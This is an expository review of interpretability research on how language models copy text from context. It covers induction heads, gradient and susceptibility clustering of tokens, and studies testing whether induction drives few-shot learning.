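If a language model repeats a phrase by chance while writing, it has one more copy to draw on for its next prediction and can get stuck repeating the phrase.

Induction heads could drive such a loop. Suppose a head attends equally to the start marker and each matching position, and to nothing else. With one earlier copy of the phrase, half of its attention goes to the correct continuation. The share rises to 67% with two copies and 80% with four. If full attention adds 5 to the continuation's logit, the head multiplies the odds of continuing the phrase by about 12 after one copy and 55 after four. A head that matches several tokens may strengthen the effect, because all the preceding tokens also match inside a loop.

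Copy suppression should weaken a repetition loop, since the model predicts every token in the loop and each one already appears in the context. On repeated random tokens, the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit of the correct token. But the same model predicts a repeated passage almost perfectly after seeing it once, so the suppression is too weak to cancel the copying.

Token-level induction may not be the only cause of loops. After Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Pythia-6.9b, the model failed to copy a list of English words and instead wrote "English-French dictionary" on line after line. OLMo-2-7b produced a similar loop of lines about translating between languages. These examples don't rule out induction as the cause, because each is a single output from a damaged model that still had weaker induction heads.

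A more direct test would start from text where an intact model is already looping. The researcher could remove the induction heads and measure how much the probability of leaving the loop rises, then remove the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. Doing the same with the concept heads would show whether they also keep the loop going.

### Diagnosing one token

Suppose a model reads "The waxwing flew off. Tom drew the w" and gives "ax" a high probability. The low loss on "ax" could come from a token-level induction head that attends to the first "ax" and copies it, or from a concept head that copied the whole word one position earlier, at "the".

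The researcher compares "ax" with "ren", which would complete "wren". Both endings produce names of small birds, so the comparison removes much of the topic's effect. The researcher then replaces the first "waxwing" with three other words.

- "Waxford", an invented word, keeps the tokens "w" and "ax" but changes the meaning.
- The Russian word for a waxwing keeps the meaning but changes the tokens.
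- The Russian word for a sparrow changes both.

The table gives invented values for the logit of "ax" minus the logit of "ren", first in the intact model and then with each group of heads removed.

| Earlier word | Intact model | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "waxwing" | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| "waxford" | 3.2 | −0.8 | 3.1 |
| Russian for "waxwing" | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
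| Russian for "sparrow" | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

With nothing to copy, the model prefers "wren". The matching tokens alone raise the difference by 4.2, and the matching meaning alone by 1.6. These add up to 5.8, close to the gap of 6.0 between the original prompt and the sparrow prompt.

The ablations support the same division. Removing the token heads eliminates almost all of the benefit from "waxford" but barely changes the benefit from the Russian waxwing, and removing the concept heads does the reverse. In the original prompt, removing the token heads lowers the difference by 3.8 and removing the concept heads lowers it by 1.4, so both mechanisms contribute to this prediction, but token-level induction contributes more.

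The model still prefers "ax" to "ren" by odds of about 3 to 1 after the token heads are removed, so a researcher who checked only which ending it preferred would have missed the larger cause. If removing the token heads had also harmed the model's prediction on the Russian prompt, as the Pythia results suggest can happen, the two groups of heads would overlap too much for this test to show how much each contributes.

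## Sorting tokens by the mechanism they share

A researcher needs four prompts, each run with and without two groups of heads, to separate two kinds of copying behind the single token "ax". A search for large gains can return thousands of tokens, many of which probably depend on the same few mechanisms. If researchers could first group the tokens by mechanism, they could trace a few from each group. Grouping by eye is unreliable because the model can predict two repeated surnames through different mechanisms, and a surname and a piece of code through the same one.

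### Comparing gradients

The gradient of a token's loss with respect to the model's weights has one entry for each weight. The entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Michaud and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses the same part for two predictions, the gradients for that part's weights should be similar, and the gradients for irrelevant parts should be close to zero. They turned this idea into a clustering method:

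1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token.
2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. Take the dot product of every pair of gradients, which gives their cosine similarity c.
4. Convert c to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c) ÷ π, which runs from 0 to 1.
5. Apply spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of the table of similarities to sort the tokens into a chosen number of groups.

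Two gradients at right angles have nothing in common and get an angular similarity of 0.5.

Michaud and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 tokens from the Pile, using the smallest Pythia model they studied, and set the number of clusters to 400. They used only the gradients for attention and MLP layers. They left out the embedding and unembedding, which have many weights and whose gradients may contain more information about the input and output tokens than about the computation in between.

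Many of the clusters had a clear theme. In one, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers, and the correct token was a different number each time. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, such as a particular punctuation mark. The researchers inspected these by hand and found that there was usually a coherent reason to predict that token, so the clusters weren't just collections of every occurrence of it.

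Even so, the method favours groups with the same next token, as we can see from the gradient of one weight matrix at one position. It is the product of two vectors, the matrix's input a and a backward signal d, which measures how the loss depends on the matrix's output. For two tokens,

cosine similarity of the gradients = (cosine similarity of d₁ and d₂) × (cosine similarity of a₁ and a₂)

The backward signal starts at the logits, where its entry for each token is that token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. There, the signals for two predictions with the same correct token always have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The similarity is usually lower when the correct tokens differ, and it can be negative. Earlier layers transform the signal, but two predictions made in the same way can still have dissimilar gradients because their correct tokens differ.

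### What happened to copied tokens

Copying would be a natural test of the method, since induction heads use one mechanism to predict many different tokens. But Michaud and colleagues removed most copied tokens before clustering by excluding any token that completed a three-token sequence already present in the context.

They gave two reasons. Copyable tokens are so common that they might have made other skills harder to find, and in early experiments the method had trouble grouping them together. The second reason reveals a serious weakness in the method, because copying is the best documented case of a shared mechanism and a method that groups tokens by mechanism ought to find it. The backward signal may explain the failure, since it starts out different at the logits for copying "drick" than for copying "four".

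The filter was also loose, as they acknowledge. In "Mr. Zeldrick smiled. Mrs. Zeldrick", the full stop, "Zel" and "drick" appear twice in that order, so the filter removes the second "drick". Without the full stops, "Zel" would follow "Mr" the first time and "Mrs" the second, so the filter would keep the second "drick", although an induction head could copy it just as easily.

The remaining tokens also needed a loss below 0.1 nats, or a probability above about 0.90. The researchers wanted tokens for which the model had a working mechanism, and guessed that these were more likely to depend on a single skill. But this rule selects by loss rather than by gain over a baseline, so it favours easy tokens. A researcher could run the same algorithm on the tokens with the largest gains.

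Michaud and colleagues also clustered 10,000 tokens using TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. This time they included tokens with losses of up to 1 bit (0.69 nats). One cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained commas after phrases such as "All of a sudden". A third contained nouns that the story had already mentioned, including "door", "wagon" and "letter".

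Because these nouns are different tokens, the cluster is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a cluster containing only "time", but it doesn't identify the mechanism. In one example, the model predicts "sun", the first piece of "sunflower", after "the". The pair "the sun" had appeared earlier, so an induction head could have made this prediction. But the model might instead have used heads that pick out a noun by its role in the story, as the name movers in GPT-2 Small pick out a person.

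### Tokens that depend on several skills

Gradient clustering puts each token in exactly one group, which makes sense if the model needs only one skill to predict that token. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on one gene, and call tokens that depend on several skills polygenic. They say it is likely unrealistic to assume that all their tokens are monogenic. Loss on most tokens falls gradually as models get larger, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic.

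This method works less well when each token depends on several skills. Suppose each skill adds a gradient of the same length, and the gradients of different skills are at right angles. Two tokens that depend on the same single skill then have a cosine similarity of 1. If each depends on m skills and they share only one, their cosine similarity is 1 ÷ m. With five skills each, it is 0.2, which gives an angular similarity of 0.56, barely above the 0.50 for two tokens that share no skill.

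In the waxwing example, a token-level head and a concept head both raised the logit of "ax". A clustering method might group this token with exact copies or with translated words, and either choice would hide one of the causes.

The theory of separate skills may be wrong. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. A smooth fall in loss could be the sum of many small skills, or there might be no separate skills. An abrupt fall could be noise, because they had only one trained model of each size. Training several models of each size from different initial weights would show whether the average loss on a token also falls abruptly.

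They also tested the clustering on a problem in which every example depends on one known skill. A small network received 100 random bits and had to output whether the number of ones among three of them was odd. There were 500 versions of the task, each with its own three bits, and a separate set of input bits indicated which version to solve.

On average, gradients were more similar for examples of the same version than for examples of different versions. But the cluster sizes fell roughly as k^(−1.1), whereas the researchers had made the k-th most common version appear in proportion to k^(−1.4). For the language model, their theory implied an exponent of about −1.08 and the clusters gave −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is compatible with the theory but supports it only weakly, because the method's error on the known exponent was larger than the gap between −1.08 and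 −1.24.

### From a cluster to a circuit

A cluster gives examples of something the model can do without explaining how the model does it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), by Marks, Rager and colleagues, including Michaud, also looked for the mechanism. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper's method as clustering gradients, then using sparse autoencoder features to search for circuits on each cluster.

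Gradient estimates of patching effects cover every feature at once, so they can automate such a search, and nobody has to choose prompts or inspect attention patterns by hand. For each token in a cluster, the program estimates how much each feature raises the correct token's logit relative to a wrong token's. It then averages each feature's estimates over the cluster and keeps the features whose average exceeds a threshold.

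The average is meaningful only if the tokens share a mechanism. Suppose a cluster has 25 surnames, and the model predicts 15 by copying and 10 from memorization. A copying feature that adds 2.0 to the logit difference on each copied name and nothing on the others averages 1.2. A memory feature that does the same for the memorized names averages 0.8.

With a threshold of 0.5, the circuit contains both features, although no single prediction uses both. With a threshold of 1.0, it contains only the copying feature and doesn't explain 10 of the names. The researcher can detect the mixture by looking at each token's effects before averaging them. One advantage of a circuit over a cluster alone is that it identifies the features that should matter, so the researcher can ablate them.

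### Susceptibilities

Instead of taking the gradient for every weight, a researcher can change the weights of one component at random and observe which losses rise and fall together. Baker and colleagues call the resulting measure a susceptibility. For a component C and a token,

susceptibility = −covariance of (rise in average loss, loss on the token − average loss)

The covariance is across many small random changes to C's weights. The average loss is over a large sample of text, and its rise is the increase from the trained model's average loss.

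The table gives invented results for four changes to an induction head in a model with an average loss of 3.0 nats.

| Change to the head | Average loss | Loss on a copied "drick" | Loss on "Potter" after "Mrs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Second | 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Third | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 3.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The changes that most harm the model's predictions overall also most harm its prediction of "drick". The covariance is 0.025, so the susceptibility is −0.025. The same changes make "Potter" easier to predict, because the damaged head no longer pushes the model towards repeating "Dursley". The susceptibility for "Potter" is +0.05.

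Baker and colleagues take a negative value to mean that the component helps predict the token, which they call expression, and a positive value to mean that it works against the prediction, which they call suppression. They subtract each component's average over all tokens, so the signs are relative to a typical token.

The random changes have to stay close to the trained model. At each step, the sampling method moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls them towards their trained values, and adds noise. In the long run, it should visit weights w with a probability proportional to

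exp(−b × loss at w − (g ÷ 2) × squared distance from the trained weights)

where b and g are numbers that the researcher chooses. The method therefore seldom visits changes that ruin the model altogether.

### Finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues computed a susceptibility for each token at each of the 16 attention heads in a two-layer model with 3 million weights and no MLPs, giving 16 numbers per token. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer, which finds the combination of heads along which the tokens differ most, then the combination along which they differ next most, and so on.

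The first combination gave all heads about the same weight and accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mainly separated the beginnings of words from their endings, so whether a token starts a word affects its susceptibilities far more than anything specific to one head does.

The second combination separated the induction circuit from the rest of the model. The two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token had one sign, while the other 11 heads had the opposite sign. The tokens at one end were mostly completions of uncommon repeated pairs, and those at the other end were mostly word endings. Baker and colleagues found the same division in all four models they trained from different initial weights.

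This is a good result for a method that doesn't use attention patterns. Gradient clustering had trouble with copied tokens, which stood out here. But the second combination accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and earlier studies had already identified the circuit in this model. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can recover a known circuit in a very small model, but not that a researcher could have recognised the circuit from the susceptibilities alone.

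A third combination gave five heads the same sign and had many closing brackets at one end. Earlier ablations had linked three of the five heads to matching brackets. The correspondence is less exact than for induction, and one of the other two heads seems to specialise in verb-particle phrases.

### 510 clusters in a larger model

Gordon and colleagues used susceptibilities to sort tokens into many groups. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile and measured the response of 32 components of the language model Pythia-14M. They then subtracted each token's average across components, which removes the response the components share.

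They then linked each of the 780,000 tokens to the 45 tokens with the most similar susceptibilities, giving closer pairs stronger links. A good cluster has strong links inside it and weak links to the other tokens, so they looked for groups with low conductance:

conductance = total strength of links leaving the group ÷ total strength of all its members' links

The search begins at a random token and follows links at random, occasionally returning to the start. It ranks tokens by how often this walk would visit them and cuts the ranking at the point that gives the lowest conductance. The search rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens. It also rejects groups that include almost every token the walk reached, which happens when it starts in a dense region with no clear edge. It then sets those tokens aside and starts again somewhere else.

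This produced 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, so at most 64% of the tokens are in a cluster. Claude Opus 4.5 described each cluster, and the researchers checked the descriptions. They also examined 30 random clusters more closely, and in most of these a single theme fitted more than 90% of the tokens.

The clusters separate different uses of the same token. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in a different cluster from those that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or the letters h, u, y, o and w as variable names after a multiplication sign. Another cluster contains line breaks in text with a limited line length, a pattern that gradient clustering had also found.

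Gordon and colleagues tested whether they needed such careful sampling by repeating the analysis with plain random noise, which ignores how much a change harms the model. They found 288 clusters, which averaged 567 tokens each and contained less varied tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The shape of the loss around the trained weights therefore seems to contain useful information.

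### Matching clusters to features

To compare the clusters with another method, Gordon and colleagues looked for matching features in sparse autoencoders. They had no autoencoders for Pythia-14M, so they used ones trained on Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the target token, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of the cluster's examples. They found matches for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). Most of the matching features met this standard on fewer than 5% of randomly chosen other clusters.

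The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the model makes its predictions. The researchers measured each feature at the target token's position, after the model had read that token. A feature that recognises the word "and" can match a cluster of "and" tokens whatever led the model to predict them. One feature matched three separate clusters of "and" after commas or in lists. A stricter comparison would measure features one position earlier, where the model makes the prediction, and check that they respond differently to the same token in different clusters.

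The half without a match may not be wrong either. Several features usually respond to a single token, but the clustering puts each token in only one group, so a cluster may combine patterns that the autoencoder separates.

### Following groups through training

The same measurements can show when a model begins to treat groups of tokens differently. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) computed susceptibilities for the two-layer model at several checkpoints. It used fixed rules to assign tokens to eight categories, including word beginnings, word endings, numbers, brackets, spacing and completions of uncommon repeated pairs, then averaged the susceptibilities in each category.

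At step 900, the categories were hardly distinguishable, and the combination that treats all heads alike accounted for 98.8% of the variation. By the end of training, at step 49,900, it accounted for 95.2%, so the share due to differences between heads had grown about fourfold. The averages changed fastest between steps 900 and 9,000, when word beginnings and word endings moved apart.

The induction circuit formed during two stages of training that ended at steps 9,000 and 17,500. As it developed, the completions of repeated pairs separated from the other tokens. The timing fits the idea that a new circuit gives its tokens a distinctive pattern of susceptibilities, though these checkpoints are too far apart to show which change came first.

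Wang and colleagues also found that many spaces, line breaks and similar tokens unexpectedly formed a separate group, which they attribute to a mechanism for counting spaces. This group is so prominent partly because the tokenizer's small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens, where a larger vocabulary would join them to words. The same general arrangement appeared in all four training runs.

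These groups appear in plots made with UMAP, which draws long lists of numbers as points in two or three dimensions and tries to keep similar items close together. UMAP can distort the distances between groups and how dense they look. The averages for each category don't depend on the plots, so they are better evidence of the changes.

### Cost and model size

Michaud and colleagues clustered the gradients of 10,000 tokens from a small model in a few hours on one A100, a graphics processor made for AI work. But the compute needed rises quickly with scale. A gradient for their Pythia model has up to 19 million entries, and the method compares every pair of tokens. 10,000 tokens form about 50 million pairs, and the 780,000 tokens of the susceptibility study would form about 300 billion. Michaud and colleagues describe their method as neither very principled nor scalable.

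Susceptibilities reduce each token to a short list of numbers, which makes the comparisons easy. Most of the cost comes from the random changes, because each component needs its own set. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost for one checkpoint as

number of components × number of samples × (time for a training step + number of datasets × time for a forward pass)

Computing susceptibilities for individual tokens in the four two-layer models took 16 A100 processors 50 hours each. Later computations cost about $2,000 for one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and about $5,000 for one of Pythia-1.4B. A research group can afford this, but computing susceptibilities throughout training costs about as much as the training itself.

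Larger models also gave fewer clusters. Gordon and colleagues found 249 in Pythia-1.4B, less than half the number in Pythia-14M, although a larger model presumably recognises more patterns. They suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more components, and that the model's responses to many patterns may blur the boundaries between clusters. It is not known whether the method would work on the largest current models.

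An automatic circuit search requires training sparse autoencoders, unless someone has already trained them for the model. Once they exist, the gradient estimates need only a few passes per token. But the search comes after gradient clustering, so it can't group more tokens than the clustering can handle.

### Weight changes and ablation

Unlike ablation, these measurements don't show how much worse a prediction would be without a component. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to the weights, which can be close to zero even for a head that the prediction depends on completely. A susceptibility measures whether two losses change together when a component's weights vary. Because the researcher causes that variation, a susceptibility is more than a correlation found in ordinary text.

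Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with zero ablation for two heads on two datasets, one of code and one of mathematics problems, and found a negligible correlation across tokens. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities contain information that ablation misses. It also means that a large susceptibility can't replace an ablation result. Neither head belonged to the induction circuit, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two measures agree for heads in that circuit.

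In a passage of legal text, one second-layer head had positive susceptibilities on repeated phrases, which should mean that it suppresses them. But removing the head produced no visible pattern on those phrases. Self-repair can't easily explain this, because the head is in the last layer and no later head could compensate. Until someone finds another explanation, "suppression" is best understood as a name for a positive susceptibility.

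Sparse feature circuits come closest to a causal claim, since each circuit implies that removing certain features should make certain predictions worse. This still needs to be tested on the real model, because gradient-based estimates of patching effects can be badly wrong when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one position.

### Shared mechanism or similar text

Tokens in similar passages will often form a cluster even if the model predicts them in different ways. The theory behind the susceptibility clusters implies as much. Gordon and colleagues describe the text as a mixture of patterns, which they call modes, and write a token's list of susceptibilities as

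susceptibilities = sum over pairs of modes of (weight of the pair for this token × model's response to the pair) − constant

The weights depend only on the text. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so their susceptibilities will be similar whatever happens inside the model. The model's responses determine which differences in the text affect the susceptibilities. If the model doesn't respond to a pattern, tokens that differ only in that pattern will also have similar susceptibilities.

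The separation of multiplication signs from marks for italics is therefore hard to interpret. Their surrounding text also differs, so a program that looked only at the nearest few words could probably separate most of them. In models with up to 1.4 billion weights, the clusters also had lower conductance than random groups of tokens. The result is therefore not an accident of one small model, but all the models were trained on the same text.

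A useful baseline would sort the same tokens by their nearby words alone, without using the model. If it recovered most of the 510 clusters, the clusters would mainly describe the text. The clusters it missed would be the most promising to trace.

A more direct test would start from predictions whose mechanisms researchers already know. For example, a model can predict "four" or "nine" by copying the word from an earlier phrase or by continuing a count such as "one, two, three". The copied examples should come from varied sources, such as novels, code and repeated random tokens, so that they share little except repetition. The researcher would first remove the induction heads to confirm that the copied predictions depend on them much more than the counted ones do.

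| Method groups tokens by | "four" by copying goes with | "four" by counting goes with |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | "nine" by copying | "nine" by counting |
| Next token | "four" by counting | "four" by copying |

When a cluster's mechanism is unknown, the researcher can trace a circuit on half of its tokens and ablate that circuit on the other half. The researcher should also ablate it on lookalikes from outside the cluster, which have the same next token, similar nearby words and about the same loss. If the ablation raises the loss by 1.5 nats on the held-out tokens and 0.1 on the lookalikes, the cluster's tokens probably share a mechanism that the lookalikes don't use. If it raises both by 1.5, the circuit matters for predicting that next token in general, and the edge of the cluster reflects a difference in the text. If the loss rises on only some of the held-out tokens, the cluster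 probably contains more than one mechanism, and the researcher should divide it before tracing more circuits.

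## What copied tokens show about learning from context

Induction heads explain much of how language models copy names and phrases from earlier text. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same heads might account for most of what large transformers learn from context. If so, a mechanism that researchers found by studying copied tokens would also explain how models do tasks whose answers never appear in the prompt.

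Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses. The narrower sense is few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model must do the same for a new case. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, it should predict "Cairo". The broader sense covers any improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text. Olsson and colleagues used the broader sense because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate particular abilities.

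### The in-context learning score

To measure the improvement, they compared the loss at two positions:

in-context learning score = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

By token 50, the language and type of document are usually clear, and token 500 is near the end of a 512-token context. The researchers chose these positions somewhat arbitrarily but report that other positions lead to the same conclusions.

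The score was below 0.15 nats before induction heads formed, then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. A score of 0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at token 500 as at token 50. The score was about the same in models of very different sizes, as long as they had more than one layer.

It's strange that the score doesn't depend on model size, since larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks. Olsson and colleagues point out that a larger model starts from a lower loss at token 50, so the same improvement is harder to achieve. This may be right, but it means we can't use the score alone to compare how well two models learn from examples.

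The score can even rise when a model gets worse. In small models without MLPs, removing most heads other than induction heads increased the score. If a head helps with ordinary grammar, removing it might raise the loss by 0.3 nats at token 50 but by only 0.2 at token 500, where the model can copy some of the tokens instead. The score would then rise by 0.1, even though no prediction improved.

### The argument and its grades

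The case that induction heads drive in-context learning has six premises:

1. Induction heads form during the same short period of training in which the score rises.
2. Smeared keys, which make induction easier, make the score rise earlier and with fewer layers.
3. Removing induction heads from small models lowers the score.
4. Some heads that copy random tokens also translate or match abstract patterns.
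5. The mechanism for matching identical tokens could also match similar ones.
6. Measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the same mechanism probably operates in both.

The ablations behind the third premise are the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the score came from induction heads, from when they formed until the end of training. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. They estimate that the compute needed to test every head grows as the number of weights to the power 1.33, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much.

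The fourth premise rests on a few examples from a model with 13 billion weights. In one, each line of a prompt followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal, and ended with the number assigned to that template. At the end of "January bird", one head attended mainly to the number after "April fish" rather than the one after "grey bird", which also contains "bird" but follows a different template. On problems of this kind, the head gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions. It also copied random tokens, so the same head can do both exact copying and abstract matching. But a few such heads can't show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

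Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also consider the argument stronger for the period when induction heads form than for the end of training. A model can change a great deal in between, even if the score stays at 0.4. The first premise is also less general than it seems from the number of models, because most of them trained on the same tokens in the same order.

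### Heads that carry a task

The table's claims are about the score and don't necessarily apply to few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether they do in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples demonstrate.

To find function-vector heads, they took a head's average output over many prompts for a task, such as naming capitals. They then shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that "Greece" might lead to "Beijing", and replaced the head's output with the average:

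function-vector score = P(correct answer with the replacement) − P(correct answer without it)

A high score means the head's output can restore the task even when the examples no longer show it. An induction head could not do this by copying, because the token that followed the matching one is usually not the correct answer to the new question.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were related. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

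The overlap affects ablation results because removing the heads that score highest for induction also removes some function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. When the researchers ignored the overlap, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. When they kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion weights had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

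The in-context learning score gave nearly the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Olsson and colleagues were therefore largely right about the quantity they measured, but it's a poor guide to few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling the score the token-loss difference to avoid confusing the two.

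The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them by their effect on few-shot prompts but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage, but the prompts had the same form. A head outside the top 2% for induction can also still do a fair amount of it. The experiment shows that few-shot learning can work without heads that specialise in induction, but it is weaker evidence that function-vector heads don't use induction.

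Induction may still help models learn to do few-shot tasks. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at around the time induction heads appeared. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler early version of the function-vector mechanism. The same heads might instead perform both functions, with induction becoming less visible in their attention. Observing the heads during normal training can't establish whether the early stage is necessary.

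### Training with less copying

Şahin and colleagues tested this by training two models with 1 billion weights on the same text, one normally and one with HAPAX, which leaves copyable tokens out of the loss. On repeated random tokens, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 attention heads ever scored above 80% for prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

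Training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the loss of copying. The researchers trained a third model, leaving out as many tokens as they had for HAPAX but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, it copied random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

They then tested the two main models on 34 tasks that call for a new answer rather than one extracted from the prompt, with five examples per prompt. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for HAPAX. The difference was statistically significant on 22 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of those 22.

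The averages hide large losses. Accuracy on classifying sentiment fell from 64.6% to 17.4%, and accuracy on sorting news stories from the AG News collection fell from 32.7% to 5.6%. Şahin and colleagues attribute these losses to label copying. Such tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct label has often appeared in the examples, and a model can do fairly well by repeating labels it has seen. To test this, they chose examples that never had the same answer as the question:

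| Task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| News topic | 32.7% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| Capital of a country | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Past tense of a verb | 55.3% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Average of all 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

With the answer excluded, HAPAX did better than the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks with significant differences. The ordinary model failed almost completely on the two classification tasks, which is good evidence that it had been copying labels.

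However, the control also unfairly penalizes models that use the examples. If a sentiment task has two labels and the answer is "positive", the control requires all five examples to be labelled "negative". Repeating "negative" is then a reasonable inference from misleading evidence, and a model that ignored the examples might do better.

HAPAX may also teach a model to avoid repetition. When the current token has appeared before, the marking rule keeps the next token in the loss only if it has not followed the current token earlier. The model can therefore lower its training loss by making the old continuations less likely. Some of its heads seem to do this. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the correct copy, compared with two in the ordinary model.

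Avoiding earlier answers would help whenever the researchers exclude the correct answer from the examples. It could also help with past tenses, because a new verb's past tense is rarely among the earlier answers. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the HAPAX model kept its ability to do these tasks than that it learned them better.

The accuracy lost with ordinary examples still matters. Someone who asks a model to classify reviews wants it to use the labels in the prompt, so copying labels is part of the task. The HAPAX model gets 17.4% accuracy on sentiment, far below the roughly 50% expected from choosing between two labels at random.

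The same experiment shows that the rise in the in-context learning score comes from copyable tokens. The score jumped during the ordinary model's training but got worse during HAPAX training. When Şahin and colleagues used only passages where neither the 50th nor the 500th token was copyable, the ordinary model's jump disappeared, and HAPAX did about as well as the ordinary model.

By a rough calculation, copying alone could produce the whole jump. Suppose a third of the tokens at position 500 can be copied and, for simplicity, none at position 50 can. If copying lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.75 nats, the score rises by 0.25, from 0.15 to 0.40, even if no other prediction improves.

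HAPAX does not rule out a role for induction. The model still copied some random tokens, so it may have had enough induction left to help with few-shot learning. A stricter version, which also left out similar tokens, had 89% lower copying accuracy than the ordinary model, and its average on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%. But that version left out so much of the training text that the drop could have another cause. It did better than the ordinary model at translation, averaging 7.9% against 4.3%.

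Part of the induction circuit remains important in the ordinary model. Removing its top two previous-token heads brought few-shot accuracy close to zero, while removing such heads from the HAPAX model reduced accuracy less. This suggests that a model trained normally and one trained to copy less can reach similar accuracy in different ways. It doesn't show that few-shot examples work through induction, because previous-token heads have other uses, such as combining the pieces of a word.

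Training also lasted only 19,900 steps, about 14% of a full Pythia run, and ended soon after the point when function-vector heads appear in Pythia models. These heads formed under HAPAX too, and they mattered more for few-shot accuracy than the heads with high prefix-matching scores. The main results come from one run of each model. Two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends, but accuracy on many tasks was too low to indicate much about what a stronger model would do.

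### Adding more examples of copying

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that strengthens them might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added artificial repeats to the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. Each repeat was a sequence of 20 random tokens that appeared twice in a row. At the start of training, about half of the natural passages came after a repeat, and this share fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size used the same amount of compute.

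The extra repeats made almost no difference to scores on 14 standard benchmarks. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, such as choosing a word from a list or changing a word's capitalization, the two smaller models did about as well with or without them. The 1-billion-weight model did best when trained only on natural text.

Sabry and Belz conclude that stronger signs of induction don't make the model rely on it more. Their measurements support this mainly in the smaller models, where adding repeats to the training text made induction heads appear in earlier layers. At 1 billion weights, the model trained on natural text had 12 heads with positive induction scores, while the one with added repeats had six. The model with more induction heads also did better, which is consistent with induction helping few-shot learning. But the repeats also replaced some natural text and made the model worse at predicting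 it, which could explain the result without induction.

They then removed the head with the highest induction score from each layer and compared the change in few-shot accuracy with the change from removing the same number of random heads:

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Added repeats, induction heads removed | Added repeats, random heads removed |
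|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

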